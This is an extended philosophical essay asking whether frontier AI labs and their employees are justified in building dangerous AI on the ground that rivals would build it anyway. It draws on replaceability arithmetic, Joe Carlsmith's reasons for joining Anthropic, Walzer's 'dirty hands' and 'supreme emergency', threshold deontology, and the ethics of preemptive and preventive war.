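If one person or company gave up some work, others might do all of it (full replacement), some of it (partial replacement) or none of it. If others would do none of it, then doing the work adds all of it to the total. Which case applies can depend on the size of the group considered, as in this example with invented numbers.

Suppose an engineer, Maya, would do 100 units of work a year on a dangerous capability at a lab, and the runner-up for her job would do 90. Hiring Maya adds only 10 units to that lab's work. But the runner-up then takes a job at another lab, displacing someone who does the same, and so on until someone leaves the industry. If that last person would have done 60 units, Maya adds 40 to the industry's work. If the labs are hiring everyone who is good enough, nobody leaves, and she adds the full 100.

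In the case of a company, suppose five labs each do 20 units of work a year on a capability that takes 200 units in all. If all five keep working, it arrives in 24 months. Suppose one of them is considering stopping.

| If one lab stops | Yearly work without it | Yearly work it was adding | Capability arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement: rivals take on all 20 units | 100 | 0 | 24 months |
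| Partial replacement: rivals take on 12 units | 92 | 8 | 26 months |
| No replacement | 80 | 20 | 30 months |
| No replacement, and rivals ease off by 10 units | 70 | 30 | 34 months |

In the last row, the lab added more than its own output because competing with it made the others work faster. A lab can also slow its rivals, for example by buying scarce chips and leaving fewer for them. Amodei's claim that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast" describes partial replacement. How much a two-month delay matters depends on what safety researchers could do with the time and on how much danger the lab removes by taking part. Weighing these is a question of proportionality.

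Each of the five labs can truthfully say that the other four would carry on without it, so each may be replaceable on its own. But the capability might not arrive if all five stopped.

### An employee who thinks the danger is real

Most people who face this choice are employees, who risk complicity, or sharing in a wrong that others direct. A getaway driver is an accomplice even if the gang had a second driver waiting. Staff at frontier labs also can't easily say they didn't know about the risks. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay*, quotes Hubinger's admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". But employees contribute in different ways. A doctor in a brutal prison may help the prisoners, help the prison run, or, often, do both.

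Joe Carlsmith wrote publicly about this question when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He had led a team studying AI risks at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and went on to co-write Claude's constitution at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives the technology that companies like Anthropic are building a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He thinks that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing the catastrophe or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this.

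He goes further than most critics in believing that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. He thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the best plan he knows of amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. In his view, cures and economic growth don't currently justify the danger. He writes that the "only viable justifications" appeal to the possibility that someone else will build superintelligence instead. He adds in a footnote that people also give bad versions of this reason, such as wanting to be part of the action.

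Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. He thought he was well suited to the work on Claude's character, and he wanted to see firsthand the pressures he had been writing about. He also thought Anthropic was good for the world on balance, though with less confidence than he would like. A frontier lab can study dangerous behavior in the newest models, share evidence of it, set an example for the industry and argue for regulation. Carlsmith thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, and he feels worse when he imagines the field without the company. He grants that imagining this properly means considering what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also distrusts any story that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

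Carlsmith doesn't think that whether Anthropic does more good than harm settles whether someone should work there, because a person might do good inside a harmful organization. He writes in a long footnote that someone who joins an organization should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is already doing, but that the effects of the particular job can outweigh this. The job might still be impermissible on a deontological view, on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Carlsmith doesn't try to settle that question, but he reports a fairly strong intuition that some of the people he knows at AI companies are right to be there.

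That is candid, but it means the step from "this would help" to "I may do it" rests on an intuition about his friends and colleagues. He also applies replaceability selectively, arguing that the company may build because others would, but that he should join because others would do his job less well. Both can be true, but an engineer talented enough to be hard to replace in safety work would probably also be hard to replace in making models more capable, so the fact that someone else would take the job would excuse less of that work.

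Carlsmith discusses correlated decisions in another footnote. Some theories of rational choice hold that if other people reason as you do, you should choose as though you were choosing for all of them. On these theories, if the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic should not race, because that is the policy it wants every lab to follow. Carlsmith replies that some competitors intend to race whatever anyone else does. Their decisions don't vary with Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't count on them to match its restraint.

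His reply answers the demand that Anthropic act as if everyone would stop, but it leaves open the possibility that some would. Altman's 2015 email and Anthropic's constitution contain much the same reasoning, so the two companies' decisions may be correlated even if a third party's are not. If three of the five labs in the example stopped together, the remaining two would start from 40 units a year instead of 80. That could delay dangerous capabilities considerably, or it could put the two most reckless labs in the lead. Which is more likely depends on who the remaining labs are and how far behind they would be.

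Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were divided. One said the post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused Carlsmith of straining to reach the opposite conclusion. This reader thought Carlsmith should have worked for an international treaty that could restrain all the labs. Another answered that Carlsmith simply weighed the same considerations differently. Carlsmith had discussed working for restraint from outside, but argued that restraint only gives safety researchers more time, and somebody still has to do the research. Other readers asked what would have to happen before Anthropic should drop out. Carlsmith raises this question in the post but doesn't answer it. He says only that such a time may come, and that he wishes he were more confident the company would act on it.

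A critic also asked why someone judging Claude's character would accept shares in the company, since an employee who holds them loses money from any decision to slow down. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but he planned to take the shares for the time being and keep thinking about it.

### Can other people's breaches suspend a rule?

Carlsmith left open whether some moral rule forbids the work outright. In another online debate, a critic of Anthropic argued that building a machine that could end humanity, or competing to build it first, is as plainly forbidden as murder. If several people are plotting to murder Bob, the critic said, you may not join in with a plan that is slightly less likely to succeed. The critic argued that we keep such rules because people are bad at foreseeing what happens when they break them for clever reasons.

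The defender replied that Bob lives if nobody murders him, whereas everyone may be in the same danger even if one lab holds back. A surgeon is allowed to risk killing a patient who would otherwise die. Few people think a country must give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. So the defender proposed an exception for cases where the disaster could well happen anyway. In those cases, you are allowed to do things that add some risk if you can also make the disaster less likely, even after allowing for your own bias.

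The surgeon is a better comparison than murder, because no lab is trying to kill anyone. But surgeons get consent first, as the critic pointed out, and operating on an unwilling patient is wrong even when the operation is likely to help. The nuclear comparison is also weak. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* argues that a state wants the bomb so that its enemy can't wipe it out, and that once both sides have one, neither wants to use it. But AI companies have commercial reasons to keep developing more capable systems. Samin also doubts that most people would be reassured to hear that a company contributed relatively little to the danger.

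The defender's exception is reasonable for someone who can lower the danger, since a rule that required everyone to accept a greater risk of death would be hard to defend to the people it was meant to protect. But every lab in a race can believe the exception covers it. OpenAI thought it would be safer than Google, and Anthropic thinks it is safer than less careful developers. The rule would restrain nobody if belief were enough, so the exception has to depend on evidence that the total danger falls, not just evidence that a rival would build anyway.

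If someone else would build a dangerous capability anyway, a lab or an engineer may make less difference than they seem to, which matters for how much harm to count against them. But even if the people at risk would gain little from one company stopping, that doesn't justify the company in helping to endanger them.

It is unclear whether a frontier lab meets the replaceability condition. If it stopped, rivals would probably take over some of its work, but nobody has shown how much, and the labs' own statements get about as precise as "nearly as fast." An engineer whose job would otherwise go to an equally good runner-up comes closer to meeting the condition, provided that the runner-up doesn't build the same thing elsewhere after being turned down.

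## Can it be right to do wrong: dirty hands

Suppose a lab is right that a worse actor would otherwise get a dangerous capability first, and that building it first would prevent a greater harm. The lab would still be risking the lives of people who never agreed to that risk. Carlsmith believes no private company should be in a position to do this. If he is right, anyone who accepts the race justification is accepting a serious wrong because the alternative is worse.

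This is the problem of dirty hands, which philosophers usually discuss in connection with politicians. *Political Action* (Walzer, 1973) took the phrase from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In the play, a Communist leader who has plunged his hands in "filth and blood" asks whether anyone can govern innocently, and Walzer didn't think anyone could.

### Two politicians

Walzer's first politician is a decent man running in an election he ought to win. To win, he has to promise school construction contracts to a dishonest ward boss, a local organizer who controls votes. He is very reluctant, because the deal is dishonest and he may wonder whether he is tempted for the sake of the cause or only for his career. Walzer thinks that if enough depends on the election, the man's supporters will rightly hope that he makes the deal. They will also want the person who makes it to have his scruples.

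The second politician takes office promising to end a colonial war he has always opposed. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the colonial capital, set to go off within twenty-four hours, and the army has captured a rebel leader who probably knows where they are. The politician believes torture is always wrong, and said so angrily during his campaign, but he orders the man tortured. Walzer thinks he was right to give the order and is now guilty of a moral crime. He thinks the politician should believe he is guilty, not just feel terrible, since a soldier can feel terrible about killing in a just war without having done anything wrong.

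Walzer bases this on how people defend themselves when they break a serious rule. Hamlet, who has been harsh to his mother, says "I must be cruel only to be kind." The first half is an excuse, because he admits the cruelty and pleads that he had no choice. The second half is a justification, because he points to the good he expects to result, still without denying that he was cruel. Anthropic's constitution also mixes excuse and justification. On Walzer's account this need not be confused, since someone with dirty hands has to offer both.

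A utilitarian might reply that guilt is merely useful, because leaders who expect to feel guilty won't break rules lightly. Walzer answers that a leader who believed this would soon stop feeling guilty. He illustrates real guilt with the example of firing squads that load some rifles with blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. Walzer is glad if this comforts soldiers who think the execution is right. But he argues that if a soldier thinks the prisoner is innocent, takes part anyway for some overriding reason, and finds the blanks comforting, he can't have cared much that the prisoner was innocent.

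Replaceability can comfort people in the same way. If an engineer believes that building a dangerous model is wrong, but feels fine on hearing that a rival would have built it anyway, she probably never thought it was very wrong.

### Three ways to live with the guilt

Walzer compares three accounts of what happens to a leader who does wrong for good reasons. The first is Niccolò Machiavelli's. He taught that a good man who wants to found or reform a state must learn "how not to be good". If he succeeds, he wins power and glory, and people forget his crimes. Machiavelli never doubts that they were crimes, but he names no penalty for them and doesn't say how the ruler feels.

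The German sociologist Max Weber describes a leader who knows that politics requires violence, accepts that he is giving up his soul, and suffers for it for the rest of his life. Walzer admires this account but distrusts it, because the leader himself decides how much he should suffer. Other people can't tell whether his suffering is real, and sometimes it isn't.

Walzer prefers a third account, from Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*. The play's heroes are Russian revolutionaries who kill for their cause and then accept execution. Walzer finds the play extreme, but he likes the idea that a particular crime carries a particular penalty, because everyone has to look closely at the crime to decide on the penalty. He compares it to civil disobedience, in which protesters break the law openly and accept the punishment. But a leader who breaks moral rules for the sake of the state seldom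 faces a judge.

A founder whose lab builds powerful AI without a disaster would end up much like Machiavelli's hero, rich and admired, and few people would ask about the risk he had taken with their lives. An executive who tells interviewers how heavily the decision weighs on him is closer to Weber's. Camus's model is the best of the three for a lab too, but a lab has to start making whatever amends it owes for the risk before the outcome is known. Camus's assassins accept their punishment after the killing, whereas a lab whose gamble goes badly enough may leave nobody alive to punish or be punished.

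### Raising the bar: supreme emergency

Walzer later set a higher standard for doing wrong than winning an election. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he defended Britain's decision to bomb German cities early in the Second World War, although the bombing deliberately killed thousands of civilians. He called Britain's situation a supreme emergency, a threat to a community's survival so grave that it may override the deepest moral rules. He thought the later raids on German cities were simply wrong, as were the atomic attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dirty hands, by Tony Coady, says the emergency ended at roughly the close of 1941. It also quotes a later essay in which Walzer rules out dirty hands when anything less than "the ongoingness of the community" is at stake.

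Nick and de Wijze (2023) say in *50 Years of Dirty Hands* that the threshold is higher in war because huge numbers of innocent people die. Walzer agreed in an interview with de Wijze that the threshold is lower in peacetime. Frontier AI training happens in peacetime, but a catastrophe could kill as many people as a war or more, so the higher threshold seems right.

A rival that would take a lab's customers, or run somewhat fewer safety tests, falls far short of that bar. A careless rival likely to lose control of a superintelligence would clear it. An authoritarian government is a harder case. Coady objects that Walzer conflates the survival of a community's members with the survival of its way of life. People who lose their freedoms under a foreign occupation may still cope, and even flourish a little, so he doubts that avoiding occupation justifies slaughtering innocent people. If a Chinese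 lead in AI threatened democracy but not lives, it would be a weaker reason to risk everyone's lives than a threat of extinction.

Frontier labs also differ from wartime Britain in that they risk causing the same sort of catastrophe they hope to prevent. Britain killed German civilians to prevent a separate evil, a Nazi victory. The worse it would be to lose control of AI, the stronger the reasons both to keep it away from a careless rival and not to build it oneself, so the gravity of the danger can't alone settle whether to build it.

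Another worry is who else may use the supreme emergency argument. *Just and Unjust Wars* made it on behalf of the Allies, and *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* raises the question of whether our enemies could use it as well. Coady notes that Walzer treats terrorists' claims that they had no alternative as a pretence, but does not similarly doubt governments that bomb cities. Walzer did later allow that terrorism might be justified against genocidal oppression. A Chinese lab that expected an American lab to help the US government dominate the world could plead supreme emergency in much the same terms as its American rivals.

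Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, replies to Walzer's critics that the supreme emergency exemption has tight limits. It covers only a country fighting a just war, and only attacks necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. These limits are sensible, but whoever claims the exemption usually judges whether the limits are met.

### Is anyone really guilty?

The philosopher Kai Nielsen argues in "There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands" that the whole idea is confused. He says that when every choice is bad, people should choose the least bad, and that they aren't guilty for doing so even if they feel guilty afterward. If he is right, and building were the lesser evil, the labs would owe nothing to the people they endangered.

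Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, answers with the standard trolley case, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and you can turn it toward one other person. Eggert grants that you may turn it. But your reason for turning it, that five people will live, has nothing to do with the one who dies. He still has his right not to be killed, so you wrong him even though you have good reason to override that right.

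The moral remainder is what you owe after a justified wrong. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Hardly anyone thinks she should have frozen, yet she ought to pay for the furniture. Eggert holds that someone with dirty hands may likewise owe an apology and an effort to put things right. Nielsen can call these debts a useful custom, but it is hard to see why the hiker should pay the owner in particular unless she had wronged him. The schoolteacher in Lagos is in a similar position to the cabin's owner, except that the lab is risking her life rather than her property.

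Absolutists also object, because they hold that some acts are wrong whatever happens. Coady explains that they usually apply this to only a few acts, such as torture or intentionally killing the innocent. Such an absolutist need not condemn the labs, which don't intend anyone's death. But absolutists have another argument that applies more directly to AI. The philosopher Henry Shue, a strong opponent of torture, once allowed that it might be permissible in an extreme emergency, but later wrote that people who rely on ticking-bomb stories are in "dreamland", because such stories distract from the decisions people really face.

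The race justification has its own idealized version, in which the rival is certain to finish, certain to do worse, and certain to lose if the careful lab builds first. If real cases seldom look like that, a flat rule against racing might work better than letting each lab judge its own case. Walzer replies to absolutists that they refuse to think about "what it means for the heavens to fall". That reply is fair when breaking the rule would prevent the disaster, but if breaking it might also cause the disaster, an absolutist who keeps the rule is taking the disaster into account.

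Coady objects that dirty hands looks like a contradiction, because it makes the same act both wrong and not wrong. He suspects that its defenders have given up absolute rules but keep a "wistful attachment to their flavour". Eggert replies by separating what you ought to do, all things considered, from whether you wrong anyone by doing it. You can say without contradiction that you ought to turn the trolley and that doing so wrongs the man on the track.

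Walzer called his own position on dirty hands paradoxical, and Coady could fairly object that Eggert defends the idea by removing most of the paradox. But someone can judge a lab without the paradox. The important question is whether a lab that was right to build dangerous capabilities would still owe something to the people it endangered, and Eggert gives good reason to think it would.

### Where a rule gives way

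A strict deontologist thinks you may not intentionally kill one innocent person even to stop other people from killing many. If building a dangerous capability were forbidden in the same way, the race justification would fail, because you may not do a forbidden thing even to stop others from doing it worse. Rawling's *Deontology* describes a milder view, threshold deontology, on which a rule forbids an act only "up to a certain threshold".

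Suppose, for illustration, that the rule against killing an innocent person gives way when killing one would save at least 1,000 lives. You may then kill one person to save 1,000, but not to save two or even 900, although a utilitarian would tell you to kill in those cases too. Threshold deontology therefore requires much more than a net saving of lives. That standard fits the labs' case because the people they endanger have not waived or forfeited any of their rights.

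Critics can object that any exact number is arbitrary, since there is no clear reason the rule should hold at 999 lives but give way at 1,000. Defenders can answer that many real differences, such as the one between night and day, have no sharp boundary. A lab doesn't need an exact figure, but it should say roughly how bad the alternative must be before it will endanger the public, and how much danger it would refuse to create whatever its rivals did. OpenAI came close to stating the second limit when it said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

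Threshold deontology also leaves open whether any wrong remains once the stakes are high enough to override a rule. Coady thinks that on this view none does, though you may feel regret. But if Eggert is right about the trolley, reaching the threshold only makes it permissible to act. The man on the track keeps his right, so you still owe something for overriding it.

### Can a company have dirty hands?

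Walzer later argued that protecting the community is what "political leaders are for". Because this is their first task, they may do things in an emergency that the rest of us may not. He thought an individual may attack only his attackers, even to save his own life, and he admitted he wasn't sure how to explain the difference. On this view, a private company could never plead supreme emergency, because nobody has given it a community to protect.

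Giorgini (2023), in *Machiavellian Variations, or When Moral Convictions and Political Duties Collide*, adds that politicians can't avoid the problem, because they are responsible for the final decisions, and that people who want clean hands should stay out of politics. The founders of AI labs could likewise have chosen not to start them. Walzer (1973) thought we probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things. People who give up that right by running for office at least have voters who asked them to serve, whereas lab founders do not.

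The case for including companies in the problem of dirty hands starts with Coady's point that a job, even political office, doesn't create moral permissions by itself. A debt collector may not torture a debtor, even if nothing else would get the money back, and a Mafia hit man has no moral duty to carry out his orders. By the same reasoning, a company can't give itself permission to endanger people by adopting a noble mission. But if the permission doesn't come from a job, it must come mainly from what is at stake, and private people can face terrible stakes too, like the person at the switch in the trolley problem.

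Walzer conceded in 1973 that people can get dirty hands in private life, and Nick and de Wijze describe how other writers have since applied the idea to doctors, lawyers, police officers and business leaders. Their business example comes from Muel Kaptein and Johan Wempe, who discuss a company deciding whether to fire employees to raise its returns, or whether to spend more on the environment than the law requires. These are conflicts between a company's interests and other people's. A lab that rushed out a model to stay solvent would face a conflict of this smaller kind, unless its own survival really mattered to everyone else's. The race justification depends on this claim, which the lab has to prove.

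Frontier labs also have some of the features that made Walzer think politics was morally dangerous. In his view, politicians claim to act on our behalf while serving themselves, and take chances for our greater good that put some of us in danger. He calls politics the politician's adventure and "not always ours", and the same could be said of a founder's attempt to build superintelligence.

So a company can have dirty hands, but it has a weaker defence than a government, which may have a duty to act where a company has at most a permission. Nick and de Wijze report that Walzer thinks a politician who won't order torture keeps his hands clean but fails the citizens he should protect. Christina Nick disagrees with Walzer, arguing that once someone faces such a choice, either course violates something important. Unlike a government, a lab that stood aside would be abandoning a task it had assigned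 itself, which weakens any claim that standing aside would dirty its hands too.

### Dirty or only spattered?

Some people in the AI industry would say that they are caught up in other people's wrongdoing and do none themselves. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein calls this having "spattered hands". She applies the term to aid agencies that worked among Rwandan refugees in Zaire in the 1990s and found that armed groups were exploiting their food and medicine. If the agencies left, they would abandon people who were suffering, and if they stayed, they would help to prolong the violence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Rubenstein denies that they had dirty hands, because they did no intentional harm.

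This describes part of what a lab does. When a criminal gets around a model's safeguards, or a rival copies the model and removes them, the lab contributes to a harm that it tried to prevent. But the aid agencies were handing out food, which is dangerous only when the wrong people get it. A lab that trains a model able to attack computer systems, or one that it may be unable to control, has itself made something dangerous. It doesn't intend the harm, but it knowingly creates the risk, so its hands are dirty from building the model as well as spattered by other people's misuse of it.

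The labs might still blame the race on others. De Wijze holds that a person gets dirty hands only when other people's immoral acts have created the situation, as the bombers' acts do in Walzer's story. In a race, though, each lab helps create the situation that the others complain about. OpenAI cited Google in 2015, and newer labs can now cite OpenAI. A lab that joined the race voluntarily has a weaker claim to be its victim than a government that has to respond to the race.

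Thomas Hobbes offers a better argument for the labs. He wrote that someone who keeps his promises where nobody else does will "make himself a prey to others". Coady replies that this argument works best for duties that depend on an agreement. If several labs agreed to slow down and one cheated, the others might no longer have to slow down. But the duty not to endanger the teacher in Lagos never depended on what rival labs did, so their cheating can't cancel it.

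Victor Tadros thinks it can be right to join an unjust war in order to restrain it, which is the closest case to that of an employee who joins a lab to make it safer. Coady doubts that a volunteer could expect to do enough good to make up for the killing the army would demand of him, though he is more sympathetic to a conscript who does what good he can. The employee is a volunteer, and should ask whether one person's influence can outweigh the work the lab will expect in return. But engineers can refuse a task or resign far more easily than soldiers can, so Coady's doubt is a weaker objection to their joining.

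### What the constitution admits

These arguments suggest four things that someone who pleads dirty hands must be able to show:

- A real moral conflict: the agent can't avoid both the wrong and the disaster.
- A good motive: the agent acts to prevent the greater harm, and isn't using it as a pretext.
- Open acknowledgement: the agent says what the wrong is and who suffers it.
- Acceptance of a cost: the agent pays something for the wrong, and doesn't set the price alone.

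Askell and colleagues' admission that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would develop AI more cautiously is a good start on the first. It shows that Anthropic sees its situation as bad and would prefer another. But it doesn't establish that the company had no safer way to reduce the danger. If it had one, it faced no real conflict and simply made a choice it regrets.

Walzer doesn't require pure motives. He thinks a politician can't serve us without also serving himself, because success brings him power and glory. A reasonable test of a lab's motives is whether it would be content for an equally careful rival to win. OpenAI's promise to step aside for such a rival was evidence that it would, but Altman has since left the promise out of the company's principles. Anthropic's constitution says that commercial success helps the company's mission, but this doesn't show whether Anthropic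 would be content with such an outcome, because an insincere company would also find it convenient to say.

The admission is weakest as an acknowledgement of wrongdoing, which is what it most resembles. Suppose Walzer's politician, asked about the prisoner, said that a more peaceful country would not need to torture anyone. That would be true, but it would leave out that he gave the order. The constitution similarly faults the civilization Anthropic works in. It goes further by accepting "full responsibility" for what the company does, but it doesn't say that the company wrongs anybody. To acknowledge the wrong fully, Anthropic would have to tell the public that it is endangering them without their agreement, and that this wrongs them even if the company is right to do it.

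Nick and de Wijze describe Richard Bellamy's view that democratic politicians should hide their dirty hands under "clean gloves" so that citizens don't lose faith in democracy. Even on that view, the concealment is a second wrong, because it stops citizens from holding their leaders to account. A company can't use this argument, because the public has no comparable interest in keeping its faith in a company.

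Anthropic has made some sacrifices. It delayed releasing the first Claude, and it spends money on running safety filters. These measures reduce the danger, which is more useful than remorse. But they don't make amends for the danger that remains, just as driving more slowly doesn't make amends to the people a driver still endangers. The constitution doesn't specify any sacrifice the company will make for that remaining risk, or any outsider who could set one.

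Those who do wrong out of necessity also have a duty to change the situation that made it necessary. Coady argues that a leader who inherits an unjust war may have to continue it briefly in order to end it well, but that his plea of necessity is unconvincing unless he works to prevent another. Eggert agrees that dirty hands are an emergency measure, and that we should change the institutions that made the wrong necessary. Amodei's call for pacing and OpenAI's proposal for shared limits both count in the labs' favor, but they would count for more if either company had said what it would give up to secure such an agreement.

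Anthropic and OpenAI do not meet the dirty-hands standard, because neither has acknowledged wronging the people it endangers or accepted a burden for doing so. A company could in principle be right to commit a grave wrong to prevent a worse one, but whether the labs face such a choice is undetermined. Their failure to meet the standard doesn't show that building is impermissible, but it leaves them with an unmet obligation even if they are right to build.

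## How near and how definite a threat must be

A lab can use the dirty-hands defense only if it faces a disaster that its wrongdoing would prevent. But when the lab decides to build, its rival's dangerous capability is usually months or years away, and the rival may never misuse it. The debate over preemptive war offers ways to judge whether such a threat is near and definite enough.

### The *Caroline* and the Six-Day War

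During a rebellion in Upper Canada in 1837, American sympathizers used a steamboat, the *Caroline*, to supply rebels camped on an island in the Niagara River. On the night of December 29, Canadian militiamen crossed to the American side, drove off the crew, set the boat on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Britain called the raid self-defense. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, answered that Britain would have to show a need so "instant, overwhelming" that it left no other option and no time to deliberate. Britain would also have to show that the militiamen had done nothing excessive. These requirements became the *Caroline* test. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg Tribunal used it to reject Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to prevent an Allied landing.

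No frontier lab could pass this test, because a company that spends months planning and paying for a new model has time to deliberate.

Walzer thinks the test is too strict even for states. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he allows a first strike against a "sufficient threat", which has three parts:

- a manifest intent to injure
- active preparation that makes the intent a positive danger
- a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk

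Walzer's main example is the Six-Day War of 1967. That May, Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled a United Nations force and closed an international waterway, the Straits of Tiran, to Israeli ships. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy Israel. Egypt could keep its professional army on the border indefinitely, but Israel relied on reservists, who could not stay in uniform for long. Israel attacked on June 5. Walzer thinks Egypt probably didn't intend to start the war, which would mean no attack was imminent, but he still considers Israel's strike clearly legitimate.

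Walzer also says that boasts and insults are not threats. Nor is the military buildup typical of an arms race, unless a country breaks a limit that both sides have accepted. Frontier labs have not yet agreed on any limit to capabilities, so a rival that trains a larger model is doing what they all do, including the lab that feels threatened. An agreement on pacing would slow everyone down and also help labs and governments recognize a real threat, because secretly breaking the agreement would be evidence of a lab's intentions.

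### Why preventive war needs more

The political scientist Scott Silverstone, in the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War*, describes preventive war as "simply about fear of the future". George W. Bush's administration made that fear official policy in September 2002, when it argued in its National Security Strategy that "the greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction", and that this could justify acting even without knowing when or where an attack would come. Six months later the United States invaded Iraq, citing weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, points out that the administration was claiming a right to prevention while calling it preemption. The race justification can work in the same way as the administration's argument, so that the worse AI would be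 in the wrong hands, the less proof a lab seems to need.

David Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, considers a rule that would let any state attack a rival whenever fighting now looked better than fighting later. The rule would cover almost any pair of hostile states, such as Ethiopia and Eritrea, or the two superpowers during the Cold War. Governments immediately saw how widely it could apply. Haqqani (2003), in *Why India Cannot Afford a Pre-Emptive Strike on Pakistan*, reported that during the invasion of Iraq, India's foreign minister claimed "a much better case" for preemptive action against Pakistan than America had in Iraq. The Bush administration quickly told India not to use the war as a pretext.

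Luban also distrusts the forecasts. Reasonable people disagree about risks, and most people judge badly when the stakes are high. Even a rival's leaders may not know what they will want in a few years. Once a preventive war has begun, nobody can find out whether the threat was real. Similarly, a lab that built a dangerous capability first and avoided a catastrophe could credit its own caution, but nobody would learn what its rival would have done.

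His argument that the permission itself creates threats also applies to AI. If India may attack Pakistan because of a forecast, Pakistan has a new reason to fear India, and therefore a better case for attacking first. Similarly, if labs may build a dangerous capability because their rivals might, each lab's work can give the others more reason to build, even if all of them are acting in good faith.

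Luban does allow a narrow exception, in which the likely victim may strike first at a state whose militarism, violent ideology, record of violence and growing arsenal together make an attack very likely, as with Nazi Germany in the mid-1930s. For these states he measures imminence by probability instead of time, and offers 80 percent as an example threshold. *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* also uses certainty rather than nearness as the test, and Dipert thinks a few preventive wars could be justified if the evidence were strong enough.

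But Luban doesn't think small yearly risks add up to an imminent attack. If the chance of an attack is 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one attack reaches 80 percent after a little over 15 years. Yet a risk of 10 percent a year suggests that the rival probably doesn't intend to attack. Luban therefore asks for facts about that rival's record, policies and likely intentions. He would have accepted confirmed evidence that Saddam Hussein was seeking nuclear weapons to give to terrorists, but not the possibility that some unknown successor might one day do so.

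Threats to prosperity don't count either. Japan depended on imported raw materials that the American navy could cut off, so a rule that covered economic threats would have justified the attack on Pearl Harbor. A government that wants to win the AI race to keep its country rich can't appeal to Luban's exception.

### Three threats compared

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a government plans to use an AI model to disable a neighbor's defenses before invading, and that it has begun training the model. That is good evidence of intent and preparation. Waiting would also increase the risk if the neighbor would not have time to prepare its defenses after the model was finished.

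McMahan describes a similar case. An illness will paralyze you temporarily in about a week, and an old enemy has written a detailed plan in his diary to kill you while you can't move. The police think you are delusional, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan believes you may kill him first if nothing else will save you, even though the attack is not imminent. Lab leaders would need comparable evidence to make the same argument about a hostile government.

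A careless lab a few months behind the leader doesn't intend to injure anyone, so on Walzer's test it isn't a sufficient threat. That seems too generous to the lab. If a man stores dynamite in his apartment, his neighbors may act even if he doesn't want to hurt them. Luban would still not permit a war over carelessness, partly because a rule that ignored where the harm came from would let states attack heavy polluters. But building a model is a much milder response than war, so it seems fair to accept serious carelessness in place of intent. The evidence would have to be specific, such as tests the rival skipped or warnings it ignored. Being less careful than another lab isn't enough, since that is true of every lab except the most careful one.

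The justification is much weaker when the threat comes from an unnamed future actor. Nobody can point to that actor's intentions or preparations, and without some idea of when it will arrive, nobody can show that waiting a year would make things much worse. Amodei's claim that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast" is about such an actor unless he says who the others are.

One could argue that if a capability keeps getting cheaper, somebody dangerous will almost certainly get it eventually. This is a good reason to prepare even without knowing when, just as a town on a river can build a levee without knowing which year the flood will come. But building a dangerous capability, unlike building a levee, can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. A threat this vague can therefore justify repairing software and stockpiling vaccines much more easily than building the capability itself.

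### Can a lab afford to wait?

Amodei's fear that AI will soon build better AI suggests a reason to act before a threat is definite. If a technological lead compounds, a rival that pulls ahead may be impossible to catch, and by the time its intentions are clear, it may be too late to respond.

McMahan thinks there is a very strong case for one preventive attack of this kind, Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building. Israel acted before the reactor started up because bombing it afterward would have released radioactive material. It had no reason to expect an Iraqi attack on any particular date. But it had evidence of a threat as well as a deadline for acting. Iraq was still officially at war with Israel, had so much oil that it hardly needed nuclear power, and had said in an official newspaper that the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy".

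People have also been badly wrong in thinking they had to act before a rival caught up. In the decade after the Second World War, some American officials, generals and scientists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could match the American nuclear arsenal. The mathematician John von Neumann said that war with the Russians was a question of when, not whether. The United States did not attack, the Soviet Union built its arsenal, and the war never came. Luck may have had a lot to do with that, but von Neumann was still wrong to be certain.

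Taken to its limit, the reply means that a lab would never have to provide evidence of a rival's intent, because intent always becomes clear too late. The argument would then have been as strong in 2015 as it is now. A more reasonable version would require less evidence of intent and more evidence that the rival has the chips, staff and methods to pull ahead, which outsiders can at least partly check.

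### Having a weapon without using it

Defenders of the labs can also object that Walzer and Luban were writing about wars, whereas building a model is not an attack. States keep armies in peacetime without naming an enemy. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, quotes George Washington's remark that being prepared for war is "one of the most effectual means of preserving peace". Perhaps a lab may likewise build a dangerous model without naming a particular rival.

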